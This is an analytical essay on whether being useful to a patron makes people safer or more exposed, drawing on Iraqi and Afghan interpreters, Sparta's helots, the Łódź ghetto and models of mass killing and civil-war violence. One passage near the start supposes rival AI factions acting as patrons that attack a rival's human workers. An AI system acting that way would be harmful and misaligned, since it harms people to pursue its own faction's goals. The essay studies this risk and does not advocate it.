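# Whether usefulness to a patron makes a human population safer or more exposed

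## The two effects of being useful, and how safety is measured

Working for a powerful state, army or ruler can make people safer, because their employer has a reason to keep them alive, but it can also put them in more danger, because the employer's enemies have a reason to kill them. Court financiers, village militias, colonial soldiers and wartime interpreters have all experienced both effects, and the balance has varied greatly from case to case.

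Bandar Hasan, an Iraqi who began interpreting for American forces in 2004 at the age of 17, experienced both effects at once. He had grown up a couple of miles from the base where he worked, north of Baghdad. *Oregon family helps bring trusted Iraqi translator to America* (Cohen, 2009) describes how he wore sunglasses and a mask on patrol, used the code name Dash and sometimes put on a Lebanese accent so that local people would not recognize him. In 2006 someone left three written threats at the house he shared with his mother, telling him to stop working for the infidel or die. According to Reason's *Bringing Bandar Home*, written by the American sergeant he had interpreted for, Hasan took one of the notes to an officer. Military intelligence told him not to leave the base for at least four months, and he complied. The base protected him from a danger he faced largely because he worked there.

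In the spring of 2007 he fell out with another Iraqi and lost his job and the protection that came with it. He fled to Kurdistan, then hid in Baghdad, sleeping by day, until he got an American visa in 2009. A 15-year-old cousin of his had helped the same soldiers in a smaller way, by telling them which roads to avoid, and had no base to retreat to. The cousin's killers beheaded him and his 10-year-old brother and left the bodies at the fence.

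A *patron* is the state, army or ruler that a population works for and that may protect it. The *client population* is the group whose work, information or fighting serves a patron it does not control, here the Iraqis who worked for the United States. A *rival* is an enemy of the patron that gains when the patron loses those services. *Usefulness* is what the patron would lose if the client population stopped serving it. Iraqi interpreters were very useful in this sense. A retired colonel told ProPublica, for *Foreign Interpreters Hurt in Battle Find U.S. Insurance Benefits Wanting*, that the army could not operate effectively at all without them.

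A patron can need a service badly and still care little about who provides it if the workers are *replaceable*, meaning that it can get their services elsewhere at little extra cost. Yaghdan, an Iraqi, was working on reconstruction for the American aid agency USAID when a militia recognised him and left a severed dog's head on his doorstep, with a note promising that his own would be next. In October 2006 the agency offered him two weeks of unpaid leave to deal with the threat before it gave his job to someone else, his former colleague Kirk Johnson recalls in The Daily Beast's *We Abandoned Them* (2013).

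A patron can protect people by *sparing* them, which means not harming them itself, or by *guarding* them, which means stopping others from harming them. It can spare people without guarding them. The identity badges that Johnson's Iraqi colleagues carried got them through American checkpoints but could get them killed if other Iraqis saw the badges, so people hid them in their shoes and underwear. One interpreter was seized by a Shia militia that took him for an ordinary Sunni. He swallowed his badge in pieces in the trunk of a car because he reckoned that the militia would ransom a Sunni but kill an American employee.

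The *protection effect* is how much a population's usefulness lowers its risk, because the patron spares or guards it. The *exposure effect* is how much the same usefulness raises its risk, because others attack the population to hurt the patron, to deter people from serving or to punish those who have. The question matters for AI because rival AI factions in conflict might each still need human workers, at least for a time. An AI faction is one or more AI systems that act towards shared goals in competition with others. Such a faction could be a patron, with a reason to keep its own workers alive and a reason to attack its rival's.

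### Four sources of danger

Usefulness has different effects on the dangers posed by the patron, the patron's rival, hostile neighbours, and whoever rules after the patron has gone, so it helps to consider each separately.

Patrons kill people, often by mistake. *Civilianizing Civil Conflict* (Clayton and Thomson 2016), a study of civilian militias that fight on the government's side, reports that American-led forces killed an average of 32 civilians a month in Iraq's Anbar province between January 2005 and September 2006. Being useful to a patron can reduce this danger more easily than any other, because the patron can tell its own soldiers whom to leave alone.

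The exposure effect comes mainly from attacks by the patron's rival. In Baghdad, militias posted men to study the faces of Iraqis leaving the Green Zone, the fortified American district. According to an excerpt from Johnson's book *To Be a Friend Is Fatal*, these men were nicknamed *alassas*, and Yaghdan had avoided them for three years by varying the gates he used. A patron may also have several rivals, and some of its allies may go after the people who help it. Steve Miska, an American officer who served in Baghdad in 2006 and 2007, recalled in *Why Failing to Help Our Afghan Interpreters Would Be a Disaster* (2021) that al-Qaida in Iraq and a Shia militia both went after his interpreters, as people in the American-backed Iraqi government sometimes did.

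Neighbours often inform for private reasons. *How "Free" Is Free Riding in Civil Wars?* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2007) repeats an American adviser's story from Vietnam about an informant who wiped out three generations of family debt by reporting the creditors as communist agents. Neighbours can also identify a patron's local contacts to its rival. According to the regional government, civilians in Kharkiv gave Russian troops lists of local people with links to the Ukrainian military. *Civilian Collaboration and Reprisals Behind Ukraine's Front Lines* (Edwards) discusses this case alongside other occupations in which local politicians used the occupier to get rid of their opponents.

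The last danger comes when the patron leaves or loses. Edwards cites research on the Spanish Civil War which found that when the side that had first held a territory regained it, revenge killings occurred in the places that had seen more violence under occupation. This can be the most dangerous time for client populations, as it was for the harkis, the Algerians who had served the French army, after France gave up Algeria in 1962. An Afghan interpreter named Shinwari foresaw this danger. *The Interpreters We Left Behind* describes how, in 2011, American intelligence intercepted a plot to kill him, and he left his family with his in-laws and moved to the base. Then word leaked that the allied forces were closing bases and laying off their Afghan staff.

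Shinwari's work made him safe from American soldiers, but the Taliban hated him for it, and it would still make him a target after the Americans left. Adding up these effects takes some care.

### Safer by what measure, over what period, compared with whom

The usual measure of safety is the death rate, the number killed divided by the number at risk. A count alone, such as the 360 or more interpreter deaths ProPublica reports, means little unless we also know how many thousands did the same job and how long each of them did it.

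Kalyvas and Kocher counted the dead of the Argolid, a region of southern Greece where communist-led partisans fought the German occupiers and Greek militias from September 1943 to September 1944. The two sides together killed, as civilians, 4.82 percent of the region's men of military age. Of roughly 800 local fighters on both sides, 34 died, or 4.25 percent, so staying a civilian was about as deadly as fighting. The article, however, compares the 4.82 percent with a figure of 0.25 percent for fighters. That figure divides the same 34 deaths by the wrong number, all 13,542 men of military age, most of whom never fought, so it mainly reflects how few fighters there were.

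Death rates also leave out other harm, such as capture. Kalyvas and Kocher analyse the records of the Phoenix Program, an American and South Vietnamese effort to find and capture or kill the Vietcong's secret agents. The program killed slightly under 5 percent of the women on its lists but captured well over half of them.

The period counted matters just as much. The Greek count stops when the Germans leave. Three months later, 15 more of the Argolid's partisans died in the battle for Athens, compared with 20 in the whole of the previous year. Kalyvas and Kocher leave them out because killings of civilians had subsided by then, which is reasonable for a comparison of fighters with civilians under occupation. But these deaths belong in an estimate of how safe it was to join the partisans, and including them raises the death rate from 4 to 7 percent, based on the original estimate of 500 local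 partisans. The 7 percent figure is rough, because the regiment had taken in many new men by the time of the battle. The problem is usually larger for client populations, because a count that covers only their years of service stops just as the danger from the next rulers begins.

Measuring safety also requires a comparison. The same people might never have met the patron, because it did not recruit in their district, or they might have refused both sides or served the rival. Each alternative carries different risks, and refusing both sides is often less safe than it sounds. From January 1971 the Phoenix Program marked a suspect as confirmed when three independent sources, or one it considered irrefutable, had named them. By the time its database closed, it had killed 4.5 percent of the confirmed suspects and 20.3 percent of the unconfirmed ones. Kalyvas and Kocher conclude that most of the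 confirmed were real agents, with warnings of raids and places to hide, and that many of the unconfirmed were innocent people who had neither. Another possible explanation is that confirmation took time, so suspects who were killed early never got it. The database lacks the dates needed to rule this out. But the program kept collecting information about its prisoners and had still confirmed a smaller share of them than of the dead, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation.

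An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an army holds a valley for some years and then leaves. The figures are deaths per 1,000 people.

| Who does the killing | People serving the army | Neutral people | People serving the rebels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The army | 2 | 15 | 45 |
| The rebels | 25 | 8 | 1 |
| Neighbours | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| *Total while the army stays* | *32* | *28* | *52* |
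| Whoever rules afterwards | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| *Total for both periods* | *62* | *34* | *54* |

While the army stays, the people who serve it are safer than those who serve the rebels but a little less safe than the neutrals. Over both periods together, they are the worst off of the three groups. An army that counted only the people its own soldiers killed would see 2 deaths against 15 and think its workers very well protected.

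Sparing is easy to see in the table, where the army inflicts 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 than it does under neutrality. Guarding is harder to see because the rebels' row shows only the 25 deaths that happened despite the army's patrols. Without the patrols, there might have been 60. From the table alone, an observer could conclude that the army's guarding was worthless, when it might have been saving more lives than anything else in the valley.

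### Why raw death rates mislead

No historian can fill in all three columns for the same person, because someone who served the army did not also stay neutral. Researchers therefore have to compare different people, and selection is a problem because those people usually differed before any of them served anyone.

Patrons tend to recruit where danger is already high. The militias in Clayton and Thomson's study come from areas that the government and the rebels are fighting over, which is why a government wants a militia there. Frightened people also look for patrons. Kalyvas and Kocher cite research finding that a significant number of the women who joined the guerrillas in El Salvador's civil war did so mainly to survive the army's scorched-earth campaign. Both patterns make patrons look deadlier than they are. If a militia cuts the death rate in a violent valley from 50 per 1,000 to 40,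 while a quiet valley with no militia loses 10, the militia appears to quadruple the risk in a raw comparison, even though it lowered the risk by a fifth.

Selection can also make a patron's protection look more effective than it is. Kalyvas and Kocher expect armed groups to turn away unfit recruits who only want shelter. If so, the people they accept would have had better odds of surviving even without the group. Risk also varies with age and sex. In the Phoenix data, an unconfirmed male suspect of military age had an estimated 22 percent chance of being killed, compared with 9 percent for a boy or an older man. Comparing young male interpreters with the whole Iraqi population would therefore overstate the danger of the job, because young men in Iraq were already at higher risk.

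Clayton and Thomson acknowledge that militias could be a result of violence as well as a cause, and they partly address this by matching. They pair each conflict year in which a militia was active with a year that had no militia but was similar on the recorded characteristics. This gave them 189 pairs for violence by governments and 266 for violence by rebels, and their findings held up. But matching can only account for characteristics that someone has recorded. If villagers armed themselves because they had heard that rebels were coming, and no dataset includes the rumour, the pairs are less alike than they look.

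A second approach follows the same places over time. In *Adhering Indigenous Communities to the State*, Albertus studied Peru's internal conflict of 1980 to 2000, during which the government formally recognised thousands of indigenous communities at different dates. Recognition had much in common with taking on a client. According to *The Recognition of Indigenous Peruvian Communities and Declining Violence*, a summary from Stanford's CDDRL research centre, communities registered their members and leaders with the state, which gained information and could train and arm local self-defence committees. The study compares changes in violence in communities that gained recognition with changes over the same years in communities that had not, which removes the effect of lasting differences between dangerous and quiet places. It found that recognition reduced wartime violence. The timing of recognition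 could still bias this result. If officials tended to reach communities when the fighting there was already dying down, the estimated effect would include declines that recognition did not cause.

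## Why patrons spare and guard the people they need

The argument for a protection effect starts from gains like those that Peru's government got from the communities it recognised, and runs as follows:

1. The patron gains from the people's work, information or fighting.
2. If these people die or leave, the patron forfeits the gain.
3. The gain is worth more to the patron than anything it would get by removing them.
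4. So the patron spares them and pays to guard them.

Medieval towns that spared useful minorities acted on some version of the argument that patrons protect the people they need, and the leaders of several Jewish ghettos under Nazi rule staked lives on it.

Each step can fail. The patron loses little when workers are replaceable, as Yaghdan was to the American aid agency. A patron may also lose a great deal if a whole population dies but almost nothing if one member does, as with the helots, the slaves of ancient Sparta. Or the patron may want something it can get only by removing the people, such as their land, a larger share of public money or the fulfilment of an ideology. The Łódź ghetto in German-occupied Poland is the hardest test of this step, because its workers earned the Germans a good deal of money and the Germans killed most of them anyway. A patron with every reason to spare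 its workers may also decide that guarding them costs too much.

### What a ruler gains and loses by killing

*Strategic Mass Killings* (Esteban, Morelli and Rohner, 2015) models the comparison between what people produce for a ruler and what the ruler would gain by removing them. Their 2010 working paper of the same title sets out a simpler version.

A country has two groups, one of which holds power. Everyone produces the same amount, and the government taxes part of it. The government also collects income from natural resources such as oil, which need few workers. It pays out all of this revenue to the two groups.

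The group out of power first decides whether to rebel. If it does, both sides spend on fighting, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. The winner, or the group already in power if nobody rebels, then divides the revenue and decides how many of the other group to kill. Driving people out counts the same as killing them, because either way they stop paying tax and claiming a share.

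The winner has to leave the losers some fraction, λ, of an equal share of the revenue per person, because of the danger of another revolt, a commitment to democracy or pressure from abroad. If the losers are 40 percent of the population and λ is one half, they get 20 percent of the revenue.

The economists solve the model backwards, starting with the winner's last decision. Suppose the winning group has A members and the losing group has B. Each person produces y, the tax rate is t, and resource income is E. If the winner kills K of the losers, it ends up with

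(1 − t)yA + [1 − λ(B − K)/(A + B − K)] × [ty(A + B − K) + E]

The first term is the winners' own income after tax. The middle bracket is their share of government revenue, and that share grows as claimants die. The last bracket is the revenue itself, which shrinks as taxpayers die.

Without resource income, killing is never profitable for the winner, because each death costs more in lost tax than it saves in payments. With resource income, it can be profitable. Killing the whole losing group is profitable if the group would draw more from public revenue than it pays in. If the group pays in more than it draws, killing only some of its members is unprofitable too.

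In an invented example of the test, a country has 100 people, 60 in the ruling group and 40 outside it. Each person produces 10 and pays 3 in tax, and λ is one half.

| | Oil income of 100 | Oil income of 400 | Oil income of 400, output doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Tax the 40 pay | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Revenue the 40 can claim | 80 | 140 | 200 |
| *Ruling group's gain from killing them all* | *−40* | *+20* | *−40* |

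The 40 are safe when oil brings in little and in danger when it brings in a lot, unless their work is productive enough. In the middle column, the ruling group would lose slightly by killing ten of them, break even by killing twenty, and gain only by killing more. Each further death adds more to the group's share of the oil money than the one before, so the model predicts large-scale killing or none. If foreign powers would step in before the twentieth death, the ruler would kill nobody.

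The model predicts the most killing where resource rents are high and labour productivity is low. A state too weak to collect much tax is also dangerous, because it likewise gains little from its people's work. A large ruling group has more to gain from killing than a small one. Where the two groups are of similar size, each may be ready to massacre the other, and that prospect makes both fight harder.

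One disturbing prediction is that pressure on a regime to treat a minority more fairly can make killing its members more attractive, because each of them then has a larger claim. In the first column of the example, raising λ from one half to four fifths lets the 40 claim 128, more than the 120 they pay.

### How well the evidence fits

Esteban and colleagues count 152 civil wars between 1960 and 2000, 50 of which featured mass killing, and 23 wars between states, none of which did. At the civil war rate, seven or eight of the interstate wars would have featured mass killing, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. They argue that it arises because a defeated foreign population has no claim on the victor's budget, while a defeated group at home will go on claiming a share for as long as it exists.

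The choice of years favors this result. It leaves out the Korean War, which included mass killing, though the economists point out that the war resembled a civil war in many ways. It also leaves out the Second World War, in which Germany murdered Jews across the countries it had invaded. Those victims had no claim on the German budget, so such a claim can't explain why they were killed.

The evidence on resources supports the model more directly. In the published article, Esteban and colleagues compare countries, and ethnic groups within them, and find that mass killing is more likely where there is oil, gas or diamonds. The working paper's main illustration is Darfur, in western Sudan, where government-backed militias began killing and expelling people in 2003. Estimates of the dead range from 70,000 to 400,000. Sudan was becoming an important oil producer, its labour productivity was low,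 elections seemed to be coming, and foreign intervention looked unlikely. These conditions all fit the model, but because they held at the same time, it is impossible to tell from this case which of them mattered.

The evidence on labour productivity, which matters most for the protection effect, is more mixed. Among the earlier studies that the working paper reviews, two found fewer mass killings in richer countries, but another found the risk highest at middle incomes. Refugee flows are larger where farm workers produce less, as the model predicts if expulsion serves the same purpose as killing. But these studies measure the productivity of whole countries, whereas the protection argument concerns the output of the people under threat. A poor country can contain a minority whose work its rulers badly need.

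### Sparta's helots

The model also implies that people with no claim on the ruler's revenue are safe from this motive for killing, however much oil there is. Sparta's helots came close to that position. *The Sparta Game* (Ober and Weingast 2016) estimates that about 160,000 of the 250,000 people in Sparta's territory were helots, whom the citizens owned collectively. The helots farmed the land, kept enough to live on and handed over the rest. That income freed some 9,000 adult male citizens, about one for every 18 helots, to spend their lives preparing for war. Sparta could not have destroyed the helots without ending its own way of life.

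Sparta still killed individual helots. Every year the state declared war on them, and young warriors in the krypteia ("the hidden") regularly murdered helots who had in any way stood out from the mass. One death did the Spartans almost no harm, since the other helots went on farming, and it frightened the survivors into obedience. The helots' usefulness protected them as a population but gave much less protection to any one of them.

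Usefulness may even have put the ablest helots at greater risk, if their ability made them stand out. Ober and Weingast compare the helots with the farmers in Adam Smith's account of early medieval Europe, who settled for bare subsistence because "to acquire more might only tempt the injustice of their oppressors." The model of mass killing doesn't cover this sort of violence. In the model, a winner kills to have fewer people to share with, and kills either many or none, whereas the Spartans killed a few helots at a time to keep the rest from rebelling.

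### Rescue through work in Łódź

Germany occupied Łódź, the centre of Poland's textile industry, in September 1939 and soon annexed it. In early 1940 the Germans forced about 160,000 Jews into a ghetto in the city, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's encyclopedia entry *Łódź*. They did not create the ghetto for its labour. Loose (2013), in *Die Bedeutung der Ghettoarbeit für die nationalsozialistische Kriegswirtschaft*, a study of ghetto work and the German war economy, argues that officials saw the ghettos as a stopgap until they could deport the Jews, and that they wanted Jewish property more than Jewish work. After taking the property, they had to feed the people they had impoverished, and work became a way to cover the cost.

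The idea of organising this work came largely from the Jewish side. In April 1940, before the Germans had sealed the ghetto, the head of its Jewish council, Mordechai Chaim Rumkowski, offered them 8,000 to 10,000 skilled workers in return for food. "Our only way is work" became his slogan. He hoped to make the ghetto so productive that the Germans would keep it until the end of the war. By the end of 1940 it had 18 workshops with 7,000 workers, and by 1943 it had 96 with more than 60,000. About 90 percent of what they made went to the German armed forces, according to the Holocaust Historical Society's *Łódź (Litzmannstadt)*, and most of the rest went to German department stores. The workshops mainly made uniforms, but also shoes, carpets, furniture, telephone equipment and toys.

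The ghetto was soon on course to earn more than the Germans spent on it, partly because they spent so little. More than 43,000 people died inside it between 1940 and 1944, mostly of hunger. In July 1941 Rolf-Heinz Höppner, an SS officer in the regional capital, complained to Adolf Eichmann in Berlin that a local governor seemed to want to keep the ghetto because he was making good money from it. Höppner had heard that the labour ministry paid six marks for each working Jew, who cost only 80 pfennigs to keep. He also reported in the message that the regional leadership was considering a "quick-acting means" of killing the Jews who could not work.

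Loose argues that, for the occupiers, putting people to work and killing those who could not work were two ways of cutting the same costs. Between January and July 1942 the Germans deported 55,000 people they judged unfit for work to the killing centre at Chełmno and murdered them, according to the Warsaw Ghetto Museum's *‘The Streets appeared to have died out’*. By the end of September the total had reached about 70,000 Jews and 4,300 Roma. Rumkowski tried to get as many people as possible onto the workshop rolls, and eight-year-old workers became common. In June 1942 Hans Biebow, the German manager of the ghetto, complained that Rumkowski was replacing skilled factory workers with children. Adding more people to the rolls reduced each workshop's output, which was the Germans' reason for keeping the ghetto.

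Work did delay deportation for those who remained. There were no major deportations between September 1942 and May 1944, and the ghetto came to resemble a labour camp. But productivity alone cannot explain the reprieve, because other productive ghettos did not get one. The Warsaw ghetto's monthly trade with the outside rose sevenfold between August 1941 and July 1942, and it had 70,000 to 80,000 workers when the Germans began deporting its people to the Treblinka killing centre that July.

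Powerful Germans also wanted to keep the Łódź ghetto. The historian Michal Unger describes its labour as a "goldmine" for the German administration, and reports that Albert Speer, the armaments minister, pressed the regional governor, Arthur Greiser, to keep the ghetto because Germany was short of workers. Biebow was making money from it too. In a letter from early 1944, reproduced in Jewish Virtual Library's *The Lódz Ghetto*, the governor wrote that Heinrich Himmler's order to turn the ghetto into a concentration camp would not be carried out. Himmler, the head of the SS, had agreed that the ghetto could stay, but only with the Jews whom the armaments industry absolutely required.

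The agreement did not last. On 15 June 1944, Himmler ordered the destruction of the ghetto, which still held about 75,000 people. According to Centrum Dialogu's *Jesteśmy drzewami wiecznymi*, political considerations now outweighed the ghetto's production. The Germans sent about 7,000 people to Chełmno in June and July and about 67,000 to Auschwitz in August. Biebow told deportees at the assembly point that Germany needed them to clear the ruins of its bombed cities and that they would be safe there. Yad Vashem records that they did not trust him. The Germans kept back 1,000 to 1,500 people to clean up and sort the deportees' possessions. About 900 Jews were still alive in Łódź when the Soviet army arrived on 19 January 1945.

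Whether the strategy saved lives is disputed. Baranowski (2010) quotes Marek Edelman, the last leader of the Warsaw ghetto uprising, who called it nonsense to say that so many Jews survived because Rumkowski had made the Łódź ghetto a labour camp useful to the Germans. The strategy did delay the deaths of tens of thousands, and some of them outlived the war as a result. Leo Schneiderman, who had sewn uniforms in the ghetto, was sent to Auschwitz in 1944 and then to forced labour in other camps, and he survived until Allied troops reached him in 1945. The people whom the Germans sent to Chełmno in 1942 had no comparable chance. But the strategy also did great harm, because it accepted the Germans' division between people who could work and people who could not. At first the Germans made the Jewish council draw up the deportation lists.

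### Why usefulness was not enough

When the Jewish workers of Łódź were killed, local officials lost an income and the army lost a supplier. The workers' usefulness did not save them because the men with the final say valued the removal of the Jews more than anything their work could bring. Loose describes the Holocaust as economically senseless. He also judges that Jewish labour was too small a part of the war economy to affect the course of the war, and blames this on the Nazi leadership's own choices. In early 1941, when Greiser offered to send more than 70,000 Jews to work in Germany, Hitler forbade it. That October Reinhard Heydrich, who ran the security police, complained that businesses kept claiming Jews as indispensable and that nobody tried to find other workers. He feared that this would wreck the plan to remove all the Jews.

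The model can accommodate this if the ruler's payoff includes hatred as well as money. In the first column of the example, the 40 people bring the ruling group a net 40, or 1 each, so a ruler who would give up more than 1 to be rid of each of them would kill them all. With this change the model fits Łódź, but it is much less useful for prediction. Someone who measured tax receipts and oil income in advance could still predict wrongly without knowing how badly the ruler wanted these people gone.

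Łódź also shows that a patron's interests can conflict. The officials who profited from the ghetto wanted to keep it and delayed its end. They could not prevent it because Himmler, who controlled the police and the killing centres, did not depend on the income. The argument that usefulness protects a population is therefore strongest when the people who profit from the work also control the violence. Sparta's citizens did both, and they kept the helots alive as a population.

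### Sparing workers without guarding them

When a patron wants its workers alive, there is better reason to expect it to spare them than to guard them. Sparing them usually takes only an order to the patron's own troops, while guarding them takes soldiers, shelters or housing far from the fighting. A patron will pay no more for protection than it is worth to the patron, which may be very little if another worker can take over the next morning.

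The patron also decides where its people work, usually with output in mind. The USHMM entry describes how Blanka Rothschild spent more than four years in the Łódź ghetto and escaped transport to Auschwitz in 1944. The Germans instead deported her to the Ravensbrück concentration camp, then sent her to work in an aircraft factory in Wittenberg. Her labour gave them a reason to keep her alive, but also put her in the kind of plant that Allied bombers were trying to destroy.

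## Why rivals attack the people their enemy needs

Allied crews bombed aircraft factories like the one where Blanka Rothschild worked because they wanted Germany to have fewer planes, regardless of who was on shift. Other attackers target the workers themselves. The case that usefulness protects people rests on the patron's gain from their work, and the case that it exposes them adds that the patron's rival loses by that work. If the workers are easier to reach than the patron's soldiers, killing them may be the easiest way for the rival to do damage. For example, an interpreter asleep at home is easier to attack than the patrol they walk with by day.

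### Denial, deterrence and punishment

A rival may attack useful people to deprive the patron of their services (*denial*), to frighten others out of serving (*deterrence*), or to make people suffer for having served (*punishment*, or reprisal). One killing can do all three, but killing is often not the best way to do any of them.

One motive for attacking useful people is to deny the patron their work. Suppose an interpreter's work is worth 10 to the patron, and the rival gains whatever the patron loses. Killing the interpreter then gains the rival 10. If the interpreter instead changes sides and does work worth 6 to the rival, the rival gains 16, minus the interpreter's pay. People who deal in information are therefore usually worth more alive. Frank Kitson, a British officer who fought the Mau Mau rebels in Kenya, wrote that "you can't get much information out of a corpse." The political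 scientist Stathis Kalyvas quotes this remark in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War* (2006) and notes that between 1942 and 1944 the French resistance lost more people through betrayal by its own members than through German action.

For a rival that can enter a place at night but cannot stay, killing the people its enemy needs makes more sense than capturing or recruiting them, because it has nowhere to hold prisoners and no way to check on recruits. Depriving the enemy of workers achieves little when they can be replaced.

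Killing one person who serves the patron can deter many others, but only if the survivors believe that the victim died for serving, that the killers could reach them too, and that they will be safe if they stop. A threatening letter may be enough if the rival has carried out earlier threats. To hire people away instead, the rival would have to pay everyone who might serve the patron, whereas one killing can frighten a whole district.

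Rivals can punish people for past service, even if it was very brief. In 1971, during the war that created Bangladesh, a pro-Pakistani volunteer guided an army column to a rebel hideout. Kalyvas recounts that the man came home to find his three sons dead and a daughter kidnapped. The army had used him for one operation and had not stayed to guard his family.

A rival's treatment of people who stop serving helps distinguish its motives. If it only wants to deprive the patron of their help, it can ignore a retired interpreter. If it wants to deter people from serving, it has good reason to leave those who quit alone, because nobody will quit to save their life if quitters are killed too. Hunting them down may put off new recruits, but it also gives everyone still serving a reason to stay close to the patron.

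### Where armed groups kill

Kalyvas's control-collaboration model predicts where killings of this kind will happen in a guerrilla war. Neither side can easily tell who is helping the other, so both depend on local people for that information. The model divides territory into five zones, from full government control (zone 1) to full insurgent control (zone 5), and its argument has three steps.

Most people value survival above any reward for *defection*, which means helping the other side. Few therefore defect where one side has full control and would probably catch them, but more do as that control weakens.

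The second concerns *denunciation*. Suppose a villager is thinking of reporting a neighbour to the armed group she supports. She gains x, the satisfaction of being rid of the neighbour, but the neighbour's family may then report her to the other side. If her own death would cost her y and the chance of such revenge is q, she denounces when

x > q × y

The chance that her group acts on the tip affects the gain and the risk equally, so it cancels out. In Kalyvas's numerical example, x is 33 and y is 100, so she speaks up only if q is below about one in three. Where her own side is dominant, q is low. In an evenly contested village, q is high for supporters of both sides, so everybody keeps quiet. Kalyvas compares this to the balance of terror between nuclear powers.

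In the third step, the armed group decides whether to kill. In a zone it fully controls, there are hardly any defectors, so most accusations are probably false, and the group can imprison people instead of killing them. In an evenly contested zone, there are plenty of defectors, but nobody will name them. Selective violence, which picks out individuals for what they did, peaks where a group is dominant but not in full control, because defectors still exist there and their neighbours feel safe enough to report them.

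| Zone | Control | People helping the other side | Denunciations | Selective killing | Indiscriminate killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, full | Almost none | Mostly false | Almost none | By insurgents |
| 2 | Government, dominant | Some | Many | By the government | By insurgents, less often |
| 3 | Even | Many, in both directions | Almost none | Almost none | Unlikely |
| 4 | Insurgents, dominant | Some | Many | By insurgents | By the government, less often |
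| 5 | Insurgents, full | Almost none | Mostly false | Almost none | By the government |

Indiscriminate violence hits people for where they live or what group they belong to. In the model, it is a substitute for information. A group that controls a place can watch people and collect names, so it has less need to kill indiscriminately, and such violence should fall as its control rises.

The model implies that insurgents' selective killing of a government's client population is worst in zone 4, where the government can still reach people well enough to recruit them but not well enough to guard them. Because the model assumes that armed groups want to control people, it does not cover campaigns to expel or exterminate them, such as the one that destroyed the Łódź ghetto.

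### Why indiscriminate violence tends to backfire

Armed groups often kill indiscriminately as a deterrent. In March 1944 the German authorities in Greece announced that after any act of sabotage they would hang three residents of the nearest village, unless someone caught the saboteurs within 48 hours or the villagers could show that they had actively discouraged them. The Germans hoped that innocent people would restrain the guilty. South Vietnam's government tried something similar with its bombing. *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) reproduces a wartime leaflet with advice to villagers on protecting their lives, including "Do not work for the Viet Cong."

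Obeying may not make people any safer. Kalyvas describes an Italian Fascist who went to his door in 1944 to welcome German soldiers and came out with his identity card, and they shot him. In northern Greece, a former communist had left the party and thought he had nothing to fear, so he refused to run when a neighbour warned him that he was on a German list. The Germans executed him, while the active communists got away.

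When obeying one side no longer keeps people safe, they look for someone who can protect them, and the other side may be the only option. In Guatemala, the army killed so indiscriminately that even close relatives of people on the guerrillas' target lists fled to the guerrillas, who chose their victims more carefully. In the same way, a rival that attacks a whole community because some of its members work for the patron can drive the rest to the patron for protection.

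Vietnam provides the best statistical evidence. Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) found that bombing civilians shifted control of the population towards the Vietcong, the communist insurgents. Dell and Querubin came closer to isolating cause and effect by comparing similar hamlets just above and below certain cutoffs in American officials' security scores. Those just below were much more likely to be bombed, and the bombing led more people to take part in the Vietcong's military and political activities.

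Kalyvas himself calls the claim that indiscriminate violence is counterproductive a conjecture, and it clearly has exceptions, because the violence backfires only if the other side can offer protection. Left-wing groups in Argentina tried to provoke the army into terrorising the population, expecting a revolution to follow. The army did terrorise people, but it also wiped out the groups, so angry citizens had nobody to join. In *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004), Kalyvas argues that armed groups kill indiscriminately mainly because it takes much less effort than finding the right people, and that most of them eventually become more selective.

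### How the model fares against the evidence

Kalyvas first tested the model in the Argolid, the Greek region whose wartime dead he and Kocher counted. He used interviews and court archives to work out who had controlled each of about seventy villages and who had killed whom. In the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's *The Dynamics of Violence in Civil War*, he notes that the villages were ethnically homogeneous, so ethnic hatred cannot explain why some were deadlier than others. The results broadly supported the model, according to his chapter *Empirics II*. Where there was less violence than predicted, villages that had avoided killing early on may have developed a habit of answering restraint with restraint. Where there was more, the cause may have been revenge, which people usually took when they ran little risk of retaliation.

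*The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher 2009) uses the American military's regular ratings of how far the South Vietnamese government controlled each hamlet. The Vietcong carried out selective killings mostly in hamlets where they were dominant but lacked full control. American and South Vietnamese forces used indiscriminate violence mostly in the hamlets under the firmest Vietcong control. The most contested hamlets saw less of both kinds of violence. The ratings are imperfect evidence, because an official who had just heard of several murders in a hamlet might have lowered its score.

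Later studies found a pattern that the model does not predict. Vargas (2009), in *Urban Irregular Warfare and Violence Against Civilians*, examined the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries took over neighbourhoods that left-wing guerrillas had held. According to a review by Kalyvas (2012), *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War*, the paramilitaries killed selectively even where the guerrillas were close to full control. Their information came mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides, so they did not need neighbours to talk. They also killed for reasons unrelated to defection, including protection rackets and trade in stolen petrol. The guerrillas relied more on kidnapping and seizing property, which death counts do not include.

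Bhavnani, Miodownik and Choi found something similar in the West Bank and Gaza. Palestinian violence mostly fitted the model, but Israel used selective violence more often in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled. They attribute this to Israel's much greater power, which let it obtain information there, and to the split between Fatah and Hamas. Rex Douglass found that in Vietnam, too, the government could gather intelligence in contested and rebel areas. He argues that the threat of random violence frightened people into giving information, which the government then used to kill selectively.

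Kalyvas treats these findings as refinements, which seems fair, since the link between information and selective killing holds in all three. But they change what the model implies for client populations. Control of an area matters because it leads people to inform. A rival with another source of names can kill a patron's workers even where the patron is dominant, so the patron's soldiers offer less protection than they appear to.

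### The interpreters who worked for American forces in Iraq

Some interpreters in Iraq did much more than translate. Ali Adil, a 20-year-old from Basra who served with the Marines, got to know families passing through checkpoints and persuaded them to identify the people shooting at his unit, which gave insurgents good reason to want him gone. His story appears in PEN America's *Lost in Translation*, a newspaper article from early 2007 about wounded interpreters in Jordan.

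ProPublica reports that Titan, the main contractor supplying interpreters, eventually hired more than 8,000, most of them Iraqis. At least 360 people working for Titan or its successor, L-3, died between March 2003 and March 2008, and more than 1,200 were injured. Among coalition countries, only the United States lost that many soldiers.

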